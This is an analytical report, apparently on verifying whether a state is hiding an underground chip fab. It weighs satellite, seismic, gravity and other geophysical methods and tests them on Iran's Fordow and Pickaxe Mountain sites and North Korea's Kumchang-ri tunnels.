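Construction at an established base also doesn't follow the usual order. The base already had housing, roads and an airport, and two suspected explosives stores at the site's headquarters have grown since 2013, years before the new tunnel. Because new workers at the living area could belong to the air force, Shin and colleagues consider increases in personnel and traffic there unreliable signs of weapons work. Construction for other purposes has also continued. Ellis-Jones (2026), in *China's Area 51 Is Undergoing A Massive Expansion*, describes large new hangars at a flight-test airbase at Lop Nur.

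More recent work has not settled the tunnel's purpose. In February 2026, Tong Zhao of the Carnegie Endowment, a US think tank, told NPR that equipment areas and housing at Lop Nur had expanded and that crews had dug at least one new tunnel (*U.S. releases new details on alleged secret Chinese nuclear test*, 2026).

That month the United States also accused China of a secret nuclear test at Lop Nur on 22 June 2020. Rodgers and Bermudez, in *Satellite Imagery Analysis of China's Alleged 2020 Nuclear Test at Lop Nur*, compared images of the older northern tunnels from 26 March and 25 June 2020 and saw no significant change. They point out that a test could have happened elsewhere on the site, or in one of those tunnels without leaving a visible trace. If analysts can't tell from satellite images whether a nuclear explosion took place in a known tunnel, they are unlikely to be able to identify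 the machines inside an unknown tunnel.

### Measuring ground movement from orbit

InSAR detects ground movement from the phase of radar echoes, which is the point each returning wave has reached in its cycle. The phase shifts if the ground has moved towards or away from the satellite. For the radar band that the European Sentinel-1 satellites use, a shift of one full cycle corresponds to 28 millimetres of movement.

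Soft ground moves a lot around a tunnel. In 1999 JASON, a group of scientists who advise the US government, studied underground facilities for DARPA, the American military research agency. The resulting report, *Characterization of Underground Facilities* (Happer, Cornwall and colleagues, 1999), describes a tunnel 4.25 metres wide under 13.4 metres of clay at Willington Quay in England. The surface above it had sunk 2.2 centimetres after 23 days and 8 centimetres after 504 days.

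A standard rule for soft ground shows why depth matters:

maximum settlement = lost volume per metre of tunnel ÷ (1.25 × depth)

The lost volume is how much the surrounding ground closes in. For pipeline tunnels, Happer and colleagues put it at around 10 percent of the tunnel's volume. The Willington Quay tunnel has a cross-section of 14.2 square metres, 10 percent of which is 1.42, so the rule gives 1.42 ÷ (1.25 × 13.4), or 8.5 centimetres, close to the measured 8 centimetres.

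A fab hall 30 metres wide and 20 metres high has a cross-section of 600 square metres. If it lay 200 metres deep in ground as soft as that clay, the surface would sink by 24 centimetres, but a hall that size could not stand in clay. In hard rock the lost volume might be 0.1 percent, and the same rule gives 2.4 millimetres. This is only a rough estimate, because the rule comes from soft ground and assumes a long tunnel. A few millimetres would be very hard to detect on a forested mountainside, since plants change the echoes from one pass to the next.

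Pumping out groundwater can move far more ground than the digging does. In *Tunneling- and dewatering-induced rapid differential ground rebound and delayed subsidence*, Wnuk, Zhou and Gutierrez used Sentinel-1 satellite data to study Seattle, where a boring machine 17.5 metres wide broke down and crews pumped groundwater out of the surrounding sand and gravel to reach it. An area of 0.4 square kilometres sank between August and December 2014, by more than 2.5 centimetres in places. After the pumps stopped in January 2016, one spot rose by nearly 3 centimetres in about seven months.

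A wider area of about 20 square kilometres also sank by up to 3 centimetres. At one point in it, the sinking began five months after the deep pumps started. Some of the movement lasted for more than three years after the pumps stopped. This could help a verifier who arrives after the trucks have gone, because the ground may still be moving. But such a wide area gives little idea of where the tunnel is, and wells for farms or towns can cause the same kind of sinking.

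Seattle is also an easy place to use InSAR, because buildings return steady echoes and the sediments below them compress when water drains out. Hard rock compresses much less, but sometimes enough to measure. Surveyors in Switzerland found up to about 12 centimetres of settlement along the pass road above the Gotthard road tunnel, where water had drained from cracks in crystalline rock hundreds of metres down. InSAR is therefore worth trying over a mountain, but a lack of movement is only weak evidence that nothing has been excavated below.

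### Listening for blasts

Seismic stations can record digging from further away. One drill-and-blast round in a 6-by-6-metre tunnel breaks about 126 cubic metres of rock. At a typical 2 kilograms of explosive per cubic metre, the round uses about 250 kilograms. Crews set this off in many small charges over several seconds.

The global network that monitors nuclear testing is designed to detect much larger explosions. CTBTO (2026), the organisation that runs it, says the network can identify events consistent with a nuclear test from about 500 tonnes of TNT upwards, 2,000 times as much explosive as the tunnel round. The network can also detect smaller events, but its data may not show what caused them. On the day of the alleged Chinese test, it recorded two very small events 12 seconds apart, at estimated positions roughly 60 kilometres from each other. CTBTO says these data alone can't establish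 the cause with confidence.

Repeated blasting may make a tunnel easier to detect, because blasts from one place tend to produce similar seismic records and a computer can search noisy data for further copies of a known signal. Kitov (2026), in *An example of regional seismicity recovery on June 22, 2020*, applied this technique, waveform cross-correlation, to small events on that date. Trevithick (2026), in *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally*, reports that the US set off conventional explosives in a tunnel to get better at detecting nuclear tests muffled by a surrounding cavity.

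Excavating an underground fab would produce one or two small blasts a day for many months. Seismic networks within a few tens of kilometres can record such blasts, and seismologists routinely remove quarry blasts from their earthquake catalogues. Quarries blast at similar hours, so the signals could also come from a quarry. Blasts that seem to come from a mountain with no quarry or open pit are good evidence of tunnelling, but they don't show what the tunnel is for.

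### Methods that need sensors on the mountain

At close range, vibration can reveal machines as well as blasts. Happer and colleagues describe recordings from 50 metres above a working tunnel boring machine, which moved the ground by several micrometres. Pumps, fans and generators are much quieter, but many have a recognisable pattern of frequencies. An analyst can estimate where the source is with at least three geophones (small ground-vibration sensors).

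Hard rock carries vibration better than soil. Sensors can reliably record the highest useful frequencies from up to about 200 to 600 metres away in rock, compared with 20 to 60 metres in soil. A hall under 500 metres of overburden is therefore near the limit even for a sensor directly above it.

Gravity measurements detect missing mass. For a compact hall seen from some distance, the change in the Earth's pull is:

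change in gravity = G × missing mass ÷ distance²

The pilot line's main stack replaces about 92,000 cubic metres of rock, or 250,000 tonnes of granite. At 100 metres, this reduces gravity by about 170 billionths of its normal strength. The reduction is about 42 billionths at 200 metres and about 7 billionths at 500 metres, which is close to the limit of a good portable instrument. The mountain's shape and changes in rock type cause far larger differences, so a survey from before the digging would be very helpful for comparison. Gravity satellites can't detect the stack because they resolve only features hundreds of kilometres wide.

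Low-frequency radio waves can find openings because air conducts electricity differently from rock. According to Happer and colleagues, experience in mineral exploration suggests that the method reaches about three times the width of the opening, or 90 metres for a fab hall. In one test in Alaska, a company located an abandoned mine tunnel 2.5 metres wide at a depth of 25 metres, ten times its width. But the rock was unusually uniform, the surveyors took readings every 4 metres, and they already knew the tunnel was there. Groundwater makes the method much less reliable.

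| Method | Where the sensors are | Approximate reach | Effect of hard rock |
|---|---|---|---|
| InSAR | Orbit | Best for shallow or drained ground | Usually weakens it |
| Seismic network | Ground stations | Tens of kilometres for small blasts | Helps |
| Geophones | On or near the mountain | Up to about 1 km | Helps |
| Gravity survey | On the mountain or low above it | About 100 to 500 m for a pilot line | Little effect, but uneven rock confuses it |
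| Low-frequency radio waves | On the mountain | About 90 m for a 30-metre hall | Helps if the rock is dry and uniform |

Most of the underground features that published studies have detected from aircraft or satellites are shallower than a mined fab would be. Morley and colleagues found that the man-made features in their review were usually 1 to 10 metres deep, and rarely deeper than 50 metres.

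Even a good measurement might show only a large hall with pumps in it. Koopmanschap and Barten expect geophysical methods to have the same problem as satellite images when the target has no distinguishing feature. Happer and colleagues surveyed these techniques and more exotic ones, and they repeat the phrase "no silver bullets" from almost every earlier study of underground sites. They recommend combining technical methods with human sources. They are most hopeful about small sensors placed near a site. Some of these would be attached to its power lines, where changes in the current would show when the machinery runs and give some idea of its type.

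By 2004 DARPA had shown that signals from underground facilities can reveal their function and level of activity, but people had to place its prototype's sensors by hand. Under an agreement, the host would have to allow this placement. The German Federal Foreign Office's *Nuclear Monitoring and Verification Without Onsite Access* (2021) considers such an arrangement for sensitive military sites, where a government might accept instruments outside a facility more readily than inspectors inside it.

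## Testing the method on Fordow and Pickaxe Mountain

Two sites in Iran make good test cases. Fordow is a uranium enrichment plant that Iran secretly dug into a mountain near Qom. Documents later revealed much of its layout, so we can compare what could be inferred from outside with what was inside. Pickaxe Mountain is a newer tunnel complex next to the Natanz enrichment plant. Analysts have had satellite images of it since digging began in 2020, but no inspector has been inside.

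Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. Iran enriches uranium by spinning uranium gas in centrifuges, tall thin tubes connected in groups called cascades, where the gas flows from one tube to the next. Most power reactors run on uranium enriched to no more than 5 percent, while weapons use about 90 percent.

### Conflicting dates for Fordow

On 21 September 2009 Iran told the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear inspectorate, in a letter that it was building a new enrichment plant. Four days later the leaders of the United States, France and Britain announced that Iran had been building it in secret. According to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2009), Iran said it had prepared protected sites for various organisations because of threats of attack. Iran said it had handed one of these sites,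 Fordow, to its atomic energy organisation in the second half of 2007, and that work on the enrichment plant began only then.

The IAEA had commercial satellite images showing construction between 2002 and 2004, and again from 2006. Brannan (2009), in *New Satellite Image Further Narrows Fordow Construction Start Date*, reviewed a similar series for the Institute for Science and International Security, a Washington think tank. The June 2004 image shows two covered tunnel entrances and a spoil pile. Brannan saw little or no progress in images from March 2005, January 2006 and June 2006. By mid-June 2007, building materials and a possible cement store were near the entrances. He concluded that Iran's stated start date was wrong, though perhaps by only a few weeks or months.

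Brannan (2009) was less successful in identifying the purpose of the earlier digging. In *Qom Gas Centrifuge Uranium Enrichment Site in Iran May Have Been Re-purposed*, he judged that Fordow had started as an ordinary military tunnel, one of many in Iran. This judgment matched Iran's own account.

In 2018 Israel seized an archive of Iranian nuclear documents in Tehran. *The Fordow Enrichment Plant, aka Al Ghadir* (Albright, Pabian and Stricker, 2019) concludes from the documents that the military intended Fordow for enrichment from the beginning, that construction started as early as 2002, and that the story that the plant reused an existing tunnel is false. One planning table schedules the plant from September 2001 to March 2004. Iranian officials rejected the archive. Abbas Araghchi, then deputy foreign minister, called the revelations "childish" and "laughable", according to *Built inside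 a mountain and hardened against bunker-busting bombs* (Cotovio and Lendon).

If the archive is genuine, Brannan dated the digging correctly but misjudged its purpose. Nothing visible in 2004 showed whether the site would be an enrichment plant or a bunker.

### How analysts learned what Fordow was for

The White House's *Background Briefing by Senior Administration Officials on Iranian Nuclear Facility* (2009) describes how American and allied intelligence services searched for a second, secret Iranian plant. They expected Iran to build one because inspectors at Natanz would have noticed any attempt to make weapons-grade uranium there. The officials said they had known about Fordow for several years.

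Albright and colleagues report that the allies knew about the site but called it an "enigma site" because they could not agree on its purpose. In late 2007, satellite images of new work made one ally more suspicious. Another ally then gathered more information, probably from human sources. The allies became highly confident about the site's purpose only in early 2009, when they learned that Iran was installing the infrastructure for centrifuges, such as piping and measuring equipment.

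| Period | What images showed | What other sources added |
|---|---|---|
| 2002–2004 | Construction, covered entrances and a spoil pile | Plans for an enrichment plant, which became public only in 2018 |
| 2005 to mid-2006 | Little or no progress | Governments later told the IAEA that design work began in 2006 |
| 2007 | Building materials, then work that raised suspicion | Iran's claim that the plant began in the second half of the year |
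| Early 2009 | Continuing construction | Details of centrifuge equipment |
| Late 2009 | A large support building and a probable ventilation shaft | Iran's letter, then inspection |

Images put Fordow on a list of suspicious sites and showed when work resumed, but the allies weren't sure until someone learned about the equipment inside. That took about seven years from the first digging, or two to three years from when work resumed. By the earlier estimate, a pilot line could be producing wafers in under four years, so a verifier that took seven would be too late.

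The allies were also searching one country for a plant they had good reason to expect. A verifier checking several large countries for a fab that may not exist would have a harder job.

### How much rock came out of Fordow

The archive drawings show a main hall 250 metres long and 13 metres wide, with a floor area of 3,250 m². To get a volume, we have to assume the height of the hall and the total length of the other tunnels. For the table, we gave those tunnels the same 6-by-6-metre cross-section as in the fab estimate, then divided the middle fab volumes by the resulting volume.

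| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assumed hall height | 5 m | 7 m | 10 m |
| Assumed length of other tunnels | 400 m | 1,000 m | 2,000 m |
| In-place volume of Fordow | 31,000 m³ | 59,000 m³ | 105,000 m³ |
| Pilot line ÷ Fordow | 4.5 | 2.4 | 1.3 |
| Dresden size ÷ Fordow | 21 | 11 | 6 |
| One Fab 18 phase ÷ Fordow | 55 | 29 | 16 |

A pilot line is therefore probably two or three times the size of Fordow. The low estimate for a pilot line, 90,000 cubic metres, is slightly below the high estimate for Fordow. A commercial fab would require removing at least ten times as much rock.

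Intelligence agencies noticed a site that probably produced less than half as much spoil as a pilot line would, which gives some support to the view that a verifier would notice the digging for a fab. But a site that was successfully kept secret can't be used as a test case.

Fordow also shows that when work is slow, digging time can give a very high upper limit on size. An analyst in 2009 who knew only that work had gone on for seven years would have put the maximum at 840,000 cubic metres, assuming crews could remove 10,000 a month. Leaving out the two quiet years between June 2004 and June 2006 lowers this to 600,000, which is still ten times the middle estimate and nearly enough for a Dresden-sized fab.

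Predicting the layout seems more promising. Albright and Pabian (2018), in *It Fits! Qom Site Layout*, laid one of the archive drawings over satellite images and found that the drawn tunnels met the real entrances. The long axis of the main hall ran parallel to the ridge, where the overburden is usually greatest. An analyst who guessed that the hall followed the ridge would have had a much smaller area to search. A Fab 18 phase, with eight parallel halls spread over 450 metres, would need a much broader mountain.

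### Why centrifuges need so little space

The pilot line's main stack has about four times the volume of Fordow's main centrifuge hall if the stack is 20 metres high and the hall is 7. Most of the difference comes from height, because a fab needs service levels above and below its cleanroom, while centrifuges stand on the floor of a single room. Floor area explains only a small part, since the hall's floor is about 70 percent of the size of the cleanroom's.

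Centrifuges also stand close together. One early layout in the archive has 18 cascades, each 2 metres by 21 metres. Albright and colleagues estimate that each cascade held 168 machines, or four per square metre. Intel's figures for a large fab give about 19 square metres per tool, enough floor for about 76 centrifuges at that density.

And an enrichment plant for weapons doesn't have to produce much. One archive document gives a planned output equivalent to about 30 kilograms of weapons-grade uranium a year, enough for one or two bombs. Fordow could be this small partly because it was supposed to start with uranium that another plant had already enriched to about 3 percent. Albright and colleagues calculate that the same machines would have produced less than 10 kilograms a year from natural uranium.

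Fordow's small scale was a clue. American officials argued in 2009 that 3,000 centrifuges were too few to make commercial sense but about right for a bomb or two a year. A pilot line that makes AI chips at a heavy loss might look odd for the same reason. However, the officials knew the number of centrifuges from intelligence and could not have worked it out from the spoil pile.

### The rock that crews were still cutting in 2009

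Inspectors first entered Fordow in late October 2009. According to the IAEA, construction was at an advanced stage, with mounting pads, pipes and electrical cabinets in place for 16 cascades, but no centrifuges. A utilities building outside held transformers and water chillers.

Albright and colleagues describe details of the centrifuge area that the IAEA's report that November does not mention. In one of its two parts, the piping matched Iran's declaration that it would make low-enriched uranium. In the other, workers were tearing out the piping and cutting away more rock to enlarge the feed area, where ovens heat tanks of a uranium compound to turn it into gas for the centrifuges. Iran said it had forgotten to paint the ceiling and needed bigger ovens. When inspectors returned two weeks later, all the piping in that part was gone.

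Too much highly enriched uranium in one place can start a chain reaction, so plants keep it in small tanks, but natural uranium can go in large ones. The feed area was too small for large tanks, which suggested to some inspectors that Iran had designed it for uranium already enriched to 20 percent or more and was now converting it to fit the civilian story.

Not everyone accepts this reading. A government has since produced a drawing, reportedly from 2007, that shows a design for low-enriched uranium. Albright and colleagues still find the inspectors' conclusion the most convincing. They suspect that the drawing could have been part of a cover story, or one of two designs that Iran kept ready.

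Satellites could not have supplied this clue. Enlarging the feed area by, say, 10 metres by 10 metres by 5 metres would have removed 500 cubic metres of rock, or about 50 truckloads. That is less than 1 percent of the middle estimate for the whole site. Inspectors inside a suspected fab could look for similar details, such as a cleanroom ceiling nearly 7 metres high or a floor built to keep vibration away from printing machines, but they would need access, preferably before the builder had time to alter the rooms.

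### Pickaxe Mountain, watched from the start

In July 2020 an explosion, which Iran blamed on sabotage, wrecked a centrifuge assembly building at Natanz. Iran announced that it would build a replacement inside a nearby mountain, and work began later that year. Analysts therefore knew the site's location, starting date and declared purpose, far more than they had known about Fordow.

The Los Angeles Times' *Iranian nuclear site being built deep underground poses a new challenge* (2023), an Associated Press story, reports measurements by the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, an American research centre. Its analysts found four entrances, two on the east side of the mountain and two on the west, each 20 feet wide and 26 feet tall (about 6 by 8 metres). They also found two large spoil piles to the west and one to the east. Rodgers's *CSIS Satellite Imagery Analysis Reveals Possible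 Signs of Renewed Nuclear Activity* (October 2025), published by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, reports a fifth entrance on the south side. An earth bank in front of it suggests Iran wasn't using it much.

Hardening at Pickaxe Mountain began well before the site was finished. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Imagery Update Iran Continues to Harden Its New Natanz Tunnel Complex* (2022) shows crews extending the eastern and western entrances outwards in March 2022, and one of the eastern extensions covered with earth by May. Hardening usually comes near the end of surface works, so an analyst who relied on that order would have expected the site to open much too soon.

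Forecasts of when Pickaxe Mountain would be completed have also been inaccurate. The 2021 estimate from CISAC, the Stanford research centre, implied that the hall would be complete by 2023 at the latest. In September 2025 Albright, Burkhard and Faragasso, in *Update on Iran’s Mountain Facilities South of the Natanz Enrichment Plant*, judged that the complex was still only nearing completion. They noticed water flowing steadily from an eastern entrance, the only one of the four entrances that crews had done little to stabilise, and suggested that difficult rock might explain the delay.

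Fordow was also years behind its original plan. If secret or heavily guarded projects usually run late, the fab schedules given earlier are too short and a verifier would have more time. But Iran's projects faced sabotage, sanctions and the threat of bombing, which another state might not.

### How large is it?

There seems to be no published estimate of how much rock Iran has removed from Pickaxe Mountain. In *Iran’s Natanz Tunnel Complex*, Albright, Burkhard and Hannah (2022) argue from the size of the mountain that the complex could have much more floor space than the building it replaces. The mountain's size means a large hall would fit, but it isn't evidence that Iran has dug one.

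We can still set rough limits. A tunnel as wide and tall as the entrances has a cross-section of about 48 m². The low case assumes a hillside that slopes at 30 degrees and four level tunnels that each run about 156 metres, just far enough to have 90 metres of rock above them. The middle case assumes four 300-metre tunnels and 10,000 m² of halls 10 metres high. The high case assumes that a crew behind each of the four entrances advanced 100 metres a month for 40 months.

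| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| In-place volume of Pickaxe Mountain | 30,000 m³ | 160,000 m³ | 770,000 m³ |
| Spoil, factor 1.5 | 45,000 m³ | 240,000 m³ | 1.2 million m³ |
| Pilot line ÷ Pickaxe | 4.7 | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| Dresden size ÷ Pickaxe | 22 | 4 | 0.9 |
| One Fab 18 phase ÷ Pickaxe | 57 | 11 | 2.2 |

The range is too wide to be very useful, because Pickaxe Mountain could have several times the space a pilot line needs or far too little. The actual size could even exceed the high figure, because tunnels can branch and let more crews work at once.

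Measuring the spoil would help a great deal, because the three cases differ by a factor of 25 and a good pair of elevation models should give the volume of a visible pile to within about 15 percent. The page *Natanz spoil piles* shows how far the piles spread over three years, but an outline gives only their area. To calculate volume, an analyst would need one elevation model from before the digging and another from before crews began removing the piles. The site is in a desert with few plants to hide the surface, which makes the spoil unusually easy to measure.

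### A much-repeated depth

In 2023, the Martin Center used the spoil piles and other satellite data to estimate that the facility would lie 80 to 100 metres deep. The figure has since spread widely. PBS's *What to know about Iran's Pickaxe Mountain* attributes it to the Martin Center, but DW, the German broadcaster, attributes the same range to the Institute for Science and International Security, so a reader who saw both could mistake one estimate for two.

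In the CSIS study *New Satellite Imagery Analysis Reveals an Uptick in 2026 Construction Activity*, Rodgers and Comstock (2026) point out a problem with using spoil in this way. A tunnel produces the same amount of rock whether it climbs, runs level or descends. A 500-metre tunnel that descends at 10 percent leaves a pile that looks identical to that of one that climbs at 10 percent, but it ends 100 metres lower, a difference five times the width of the published range.

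Estimating a facility's depth from the height of the mountain also requires the height of the entrances and the slope of the tunnels. The Jerusalem Post reports the Institute's comparison of the two peaks, about 1,608 metres at Pickaxe Mountain and 960 metres at Fordow, but these are heights above sea level.

### The surge in 2026

The 2026 CSIS study uses six years of radar and optical images of the site to divide the work into phases. Heavy construction lasted from 2020 to April 2024, followed by a quieter period until January 2026. Activity then rose on all the site's roads at once, to the highest level since construction began.

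The analysts compared radar and optical satellite images to tell digging from other work. In radar images, flat desert looks dark because it reflects little of the signal back to the satellite, while buildings, walls and graded roads look bright. Optical images show how much soil is freshly bare. During the early phase, both measures changed as crews cut new roads. In 2026 the radar signal grew stronger while the area of bare soil shrank, which suggests traffic and hard surfaces on ground that crews were no longer digging up.

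Sharper images from July and August 2026 are consistent with this. Crews had paved roads, raised and hardened the entrances, and flattened or carted away much of the spoil. CSIS concludes that work had probably moved from excavation to construction inside the mountain.

This is useful evidence about the stage of the project, and it shows how spoil evidence can disappear. Measuring only the piles left in August 2026 would give a smaller minimum size for the facility than measuring the piles in 2024.

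Analysts sometimes disagree even about the pace of work. In late 2025 Rodgers reported that Iran had stepped up construction since the American and Israeli strikes that June. Albright, Burkhard and Faragasso, using images from almost the same weeks, saw no expansion or acceleration. Both reports described the new perimeter wall and the work at the entrances. The analysts seem to have disagreed about how much work was normal for the site.

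### What the images have not settled

CSIS lists three possible uses for the complex: the centrifuge assembly plant that Iran announced, an enrichment plant, or other nuclear weapons work such as making uranium metal. All three could fit behind the same entrances. Israeli intelligence reportedly claimed that Iran moved centrifuges into the mountain in autumn 2025, but CSIS says its images can neither confirm nor refute this. CSIS doubts that the site can enrich uranium yet, because construction continues and it saw only construction vehicles and equipment.

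Iran's president, Masoud Pezeshkian, said in September 2025 that satellite images could not show what was happening at Pickaxe Mountain and that inspectors should go and look. His government had still not let the IAEA in as of late November 2026, according to Cook (2026), in *Images show mystery site near Pickaxe Mountain as Trump makes Iran threat*. President Trump said on 26 November that any new American attack would "definitely" include the mountain, though he added that there had been no real activity there recently.

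Cook also reports a new case near Behjatabad, halfway between Pickaxe Mountain and the nuclear complex at Isfahan. Visible work began in December 2025. By 24 November 2026, when the Institute for Science and International Security analysed a new image, the site had at least four active tunnel entrances, checkpoints, a perimeter wall and what looked like an explosives store. The public learned of the site about 11 months after work became visible. On the earlier schedule for a pilot line, a similar delay would leave a verifier 33 months before the fab produced chips in volume.

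The Institute says it cannot rule out a nuclear purpose. Sam Lair of the Foreign Policy Research Institute, an American think tank, thinks the location and entrances look more like those of a missile base, but says it is too early to tell.

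## Testing the method on North Korean tunnel complexes

Iran's government has kept inspectors out of Pickaxe Mountain, so outsiders can't check their estimates of its size. North Korea let Americans check such an estimate in May 1999, when a US team walked through a tunnel complex at Kumchang-ri (also spelled Kumchang-ni or Geumchang-ri). Analysts in Washington had estimated the complex's size partly from its spoil.

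### A reactor inferred from piles of rock

Under the 1994 Agreed Framework, North Korea froze its production of plutonium for bombs in return for energy aid. A hidden reactor, or a hidden reprocessing plant to separate plutonium from spent fuel, would have broken the deal.

NTI's *Geumchang-ri Underground Facility* traces American suspicion of the site to satellite photos of tunnels and pipelines in 1989. The suspicion deepened when the US determined that the military construction crew that had built the Yongbyon nuclear complex was working there. So much soil was excavated that some people thought the mountain could hold a reactor, a reprocessing plant or both. They thought the nearby dams and pipeline were part of a cooling system.

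Wit (2019), in *What I Learned Leading America's 1st Nuclear Inspection in North Korea*, recalls that the US Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) was almost alone in finding this evidence damning, while the CIA and others called it circumstantial. Shortly before his team left, DIA analysts briefed them on the case, including their calculations from the dirt piles. The analysts finished by unveiling a plastic scale model of the mountain, with its peak missing and a reactor in a cavern inside.

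The DIA's volume estimate does not seem to be public. *Kumchangni*, a page from the Federation of American Scientists, gives 400,000 cubic metres, apparently from South Korean reports, and says this could accommodate a 200-megawatt graphite-moderated reactor. It also reports that Kim Deog-ryong, a South Korean opposition lawmaker, said in October 1998 that the elite engineers, the electric wiring and a dam proved the site was nuclear. But many large non-nuclear projects also need all three.

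### The case that digging was routine

Quinones (1998), in *North Korea's Underground Construction*, argued that month that the press had jumped to conclusions. He had been the State Department's North Korea desk officer and had made thirteen trips to the country. Its military leaders remembered the American bombing of the Korean War, he wrote, so they put many factories and most military installations underground. He had seen several digs himself:

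- At Yongbyon in 1995 and 1996 he heard loud explosions inside a mountain and watched piles of rock grow across the river. He concluded that crews were blasting shelters for anti-aircraft weapons, ammunition and soldiers.
- At Unsan, miners were tunnelling for gold, and a new highway nearby was waiting for a tunnel.
- At the mountain resort of Myohyang-san, thousands of workers walked each morning to a site with huge piles of crushed granite. They were building a hall for gifts to the country's leader, Kim Jong Il.

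The gift hall is a particularly good example, because satellite images would have shown the same crowds and spoil there that caused alarm elsewhere. Quinones's evidence about the suspected site itself was weaker. The New York Times story he was answering had placed the site 25 miles northeast of Yongbyon, and he had noticed nothing unusual when he flew close to that area by helicopter, but the actual site, Kumchang-ri, is northwest of Yongbyon.

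Three people with experience of North Korean affairs replied in *Discussion of NAPSNet Forum #21* (Kim, Cleveland and Wit, 1998). Wit, who was on leave from the State Department, agreed that North Korea was always digging but doubted that the reports rested on satellite pictures alone. Officials had eventually discounted earlier stories of this kind, but not this one.

Quinones wanted someone to visit the site. Wit objected that an early visit would find only a big hole in the ground, which North Korea could then cite as proof of innocence. He thought the United States needed the right to go back at least once a year.

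### Three days underground

The first talks on access failed in November 1998, according to the Los Angeles Times' *N. Korea Bars U.S. Access to Suspected Nuclear Site*. The two governments reached an agreement in March 1999, and a team of 14 arrived at Kumchang-ri on 20 May. Disarmament Diplomacy's *US Verdict on North Korean Facility* (1999) reprints the State Department's account of the visit. Over three days the team measured and filmed every underground area of the main complex. Excavation was almost complete, but nearly all the tunnels were still bare rock, and the team found no sign that anyone had ever installed equipment.

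The State Department praised North Korea's "good cooperation", but Wit remembers more friction. The talks on ground rules almost collapsed because the North Koreans suspected that a laser device for measuring the tunnels was for spying. On the last day, soldiers caught one of the team's intelligence analysts sketching some off-limits barracks and held the whole team for hours. The inspectors had to leave their notebooks behind but kept their videotapes.

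FAS gives the US government's conclusions, published on 25 June 1999:

- The site did not contain a plutonium production reactor or a reprocessing plant, either finished or under construction.
- Its size and layout made it unsuitable for a plutonium reactor, especially a graphite-moderated one like North Korea's at Yongbyon.
- It was not well designed for a reprocessing plant.
- Because it was a large underground area, it could support such a facility in future after substantial modifications.

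Wit adds that the modifications would have taken years.

Sceptics suspected that North Korea had moved equipment out before the visit. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Says N. Korea Site Nuclear Free; Perry Visits Pyongyang*, they pointed to satellite images of increased traffic beforehand. The bare rock is good evidence against this, since builders would normally line and drain a tunnel before installing a reactor. State Department spokesman James Rubin said the site was not yet at a stage where anyone would expect equipment other than construction machinery.

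However, the inspection could not establish what North Korea had planned to install later, so the agreement allowed further visits. A second team went in May 2000 and found the complex unchanged, unfinished and empty, according to the U.S. Department of State's *State Department Release on Visit to North Korean Facility* (2000).

### Right volume, wrong purpose

The DIA was wrong about the reactor, but it may have been right about the amount of rock. Jacob Bogle, who writes the AccessDPRK blog, says in *Bunker Busting North Korea's Nuclear Program* (2025) that the American visitors reported 6 miles (9.7 kilometres) of tunnels. Spreading 400,000 cubic metres over that length gives a cross-section of 41 square metres, or a tunnel about 6.4 metres wide and high, which is an ordinary size. If the 400,000 cubic metres was loose rock, a bulking factor of 1.5 reduces the width and height to about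 5.3 metres, which is also ordinary.

This check is rough because the DIA's own figure may have been different and the team's full measurements do not seem to be public. But it shows how analysts could have estimated the volume correctly and still inferred the wrong kind of building. The same 400,000 cubic metres would make a single hall 30 metres wide, 20 metres high and 670 metres long, and the spoil pile would look the same in either case.

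An analyst looking for a fab could have made the same mistake. At 400,000 cubic metres, the site has more than enough volume for a pilot line with double the cleanroom. But its tunnels are only about 6 metres high, and even the compact fab design needs 15.

Inspectors can learn a lot from an empty cavern by measuring its height and width. If they found only a network of small tunnels, they could nearly rule out a working fab, though the builder might enlarge the tunnels after the inspectors left. Excavating the pilot line's main stack would produce roughly 140,000 cubic metres of new spoil, so the verifier could keep watching the spoil piles by satellite. If the inspectors found a bare hall 20 metres high, they would have good reason to come back.

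The DIA's supporting clues were also real. The team visited dams under construction and an electric substation, as it had expected. The mistake was treating them as signs of a reactor when they also fit other projects.

### What access cost

North Korea first said the site was for storing food and asked for $300 million to let Americans in, according to NTI. It settled for food aid, and after the inspection it received 600,000 tons, worth about $300 million.

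Sources dispute whether this was a payment. The Arms Control Association reports that Washington agreed to a pilot project for growing potatoes and insisted that the food was strictly humanitarian. The United States had already donated 500,000 tons in 1998, so the increase was 100,000 tons, or about $50 million at NTI's valuation.

The inspection also came nine months after the New York Times story in August 1998. That is about a fifth of the 44 months estimated for digging and fitting out a pilot line. A verifier could accept that delay for one site, but probably not for every suspicious tunnel in a country like North Korea.

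### How many tunnels there are

Counts of North Korea's underground sites vary widely. The Seattle Times' *Thousands of North Korean tunnels hide arms secrets* (2003) quotes a South Korean intelligence source who estimated several hundred large underground factories and more than 10,000 smaller facilities. Joseph Bermudez, an expert on the North Korean military, put the total at 11,000 to 14,000. Bogle counts a little over 2,500 publicly verified sites, including hardened artillery positions, in *The Largest Underground Sites in North Korea* (2022). He says totals as high as 14,000 would have to include civilian bomb shelters and covered bunkers. 38 North's *More Underground Facilities Near Yongbyon* refers only to scores of underground facilities and hundreds of smaller tunnel systems.

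Much of the gap therefore comes from what each source counts. The several hundred large factories matter most to a verifier, because their number makes even a fairly good clue misleading. Suppose one of 300 such factories contains a fab, and some clue appears at 90 percent of fabs but only 10 percent of other sites. The clue would turn up at about 30 sites without a fab, so any one flagged site would have only about a 3 percent chance of containing the fab.

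People who work inside a tunnel complex may not know what it is for either. The Seattle Times interviewed a North Korean man, called K, who spent nine years at a weapons facility with a corridor running nearly 800 yards into a mountain. He carried sealed cartons but never learned what was in them. Some of his colleagues said the facility made chemical weapons. Human sources were probably decisive at Fordow, but K's account suggests that an ordinary labourer may be able to confirm little more than that a tunnel exists.

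### Why joining the portals is not a measurement

Most published sizes for the biggest sites describe the hill more than the excavation. The Kanggye General Tractor Plant, which Bogle calls the country's largest underground arms factory, runs into a hill 1.8 kilometres long and employs an estimated 20,000 people, but he says its exact size is unknown. For the Panghyon aircraft factory, Bogle gives a possible underground area of 100,000 m² or more, based on an entrance 14 metres wide and 91 metres of overburden. Those figures show that the hill has room for a large factory, but they don't confirm that anyone dug one.

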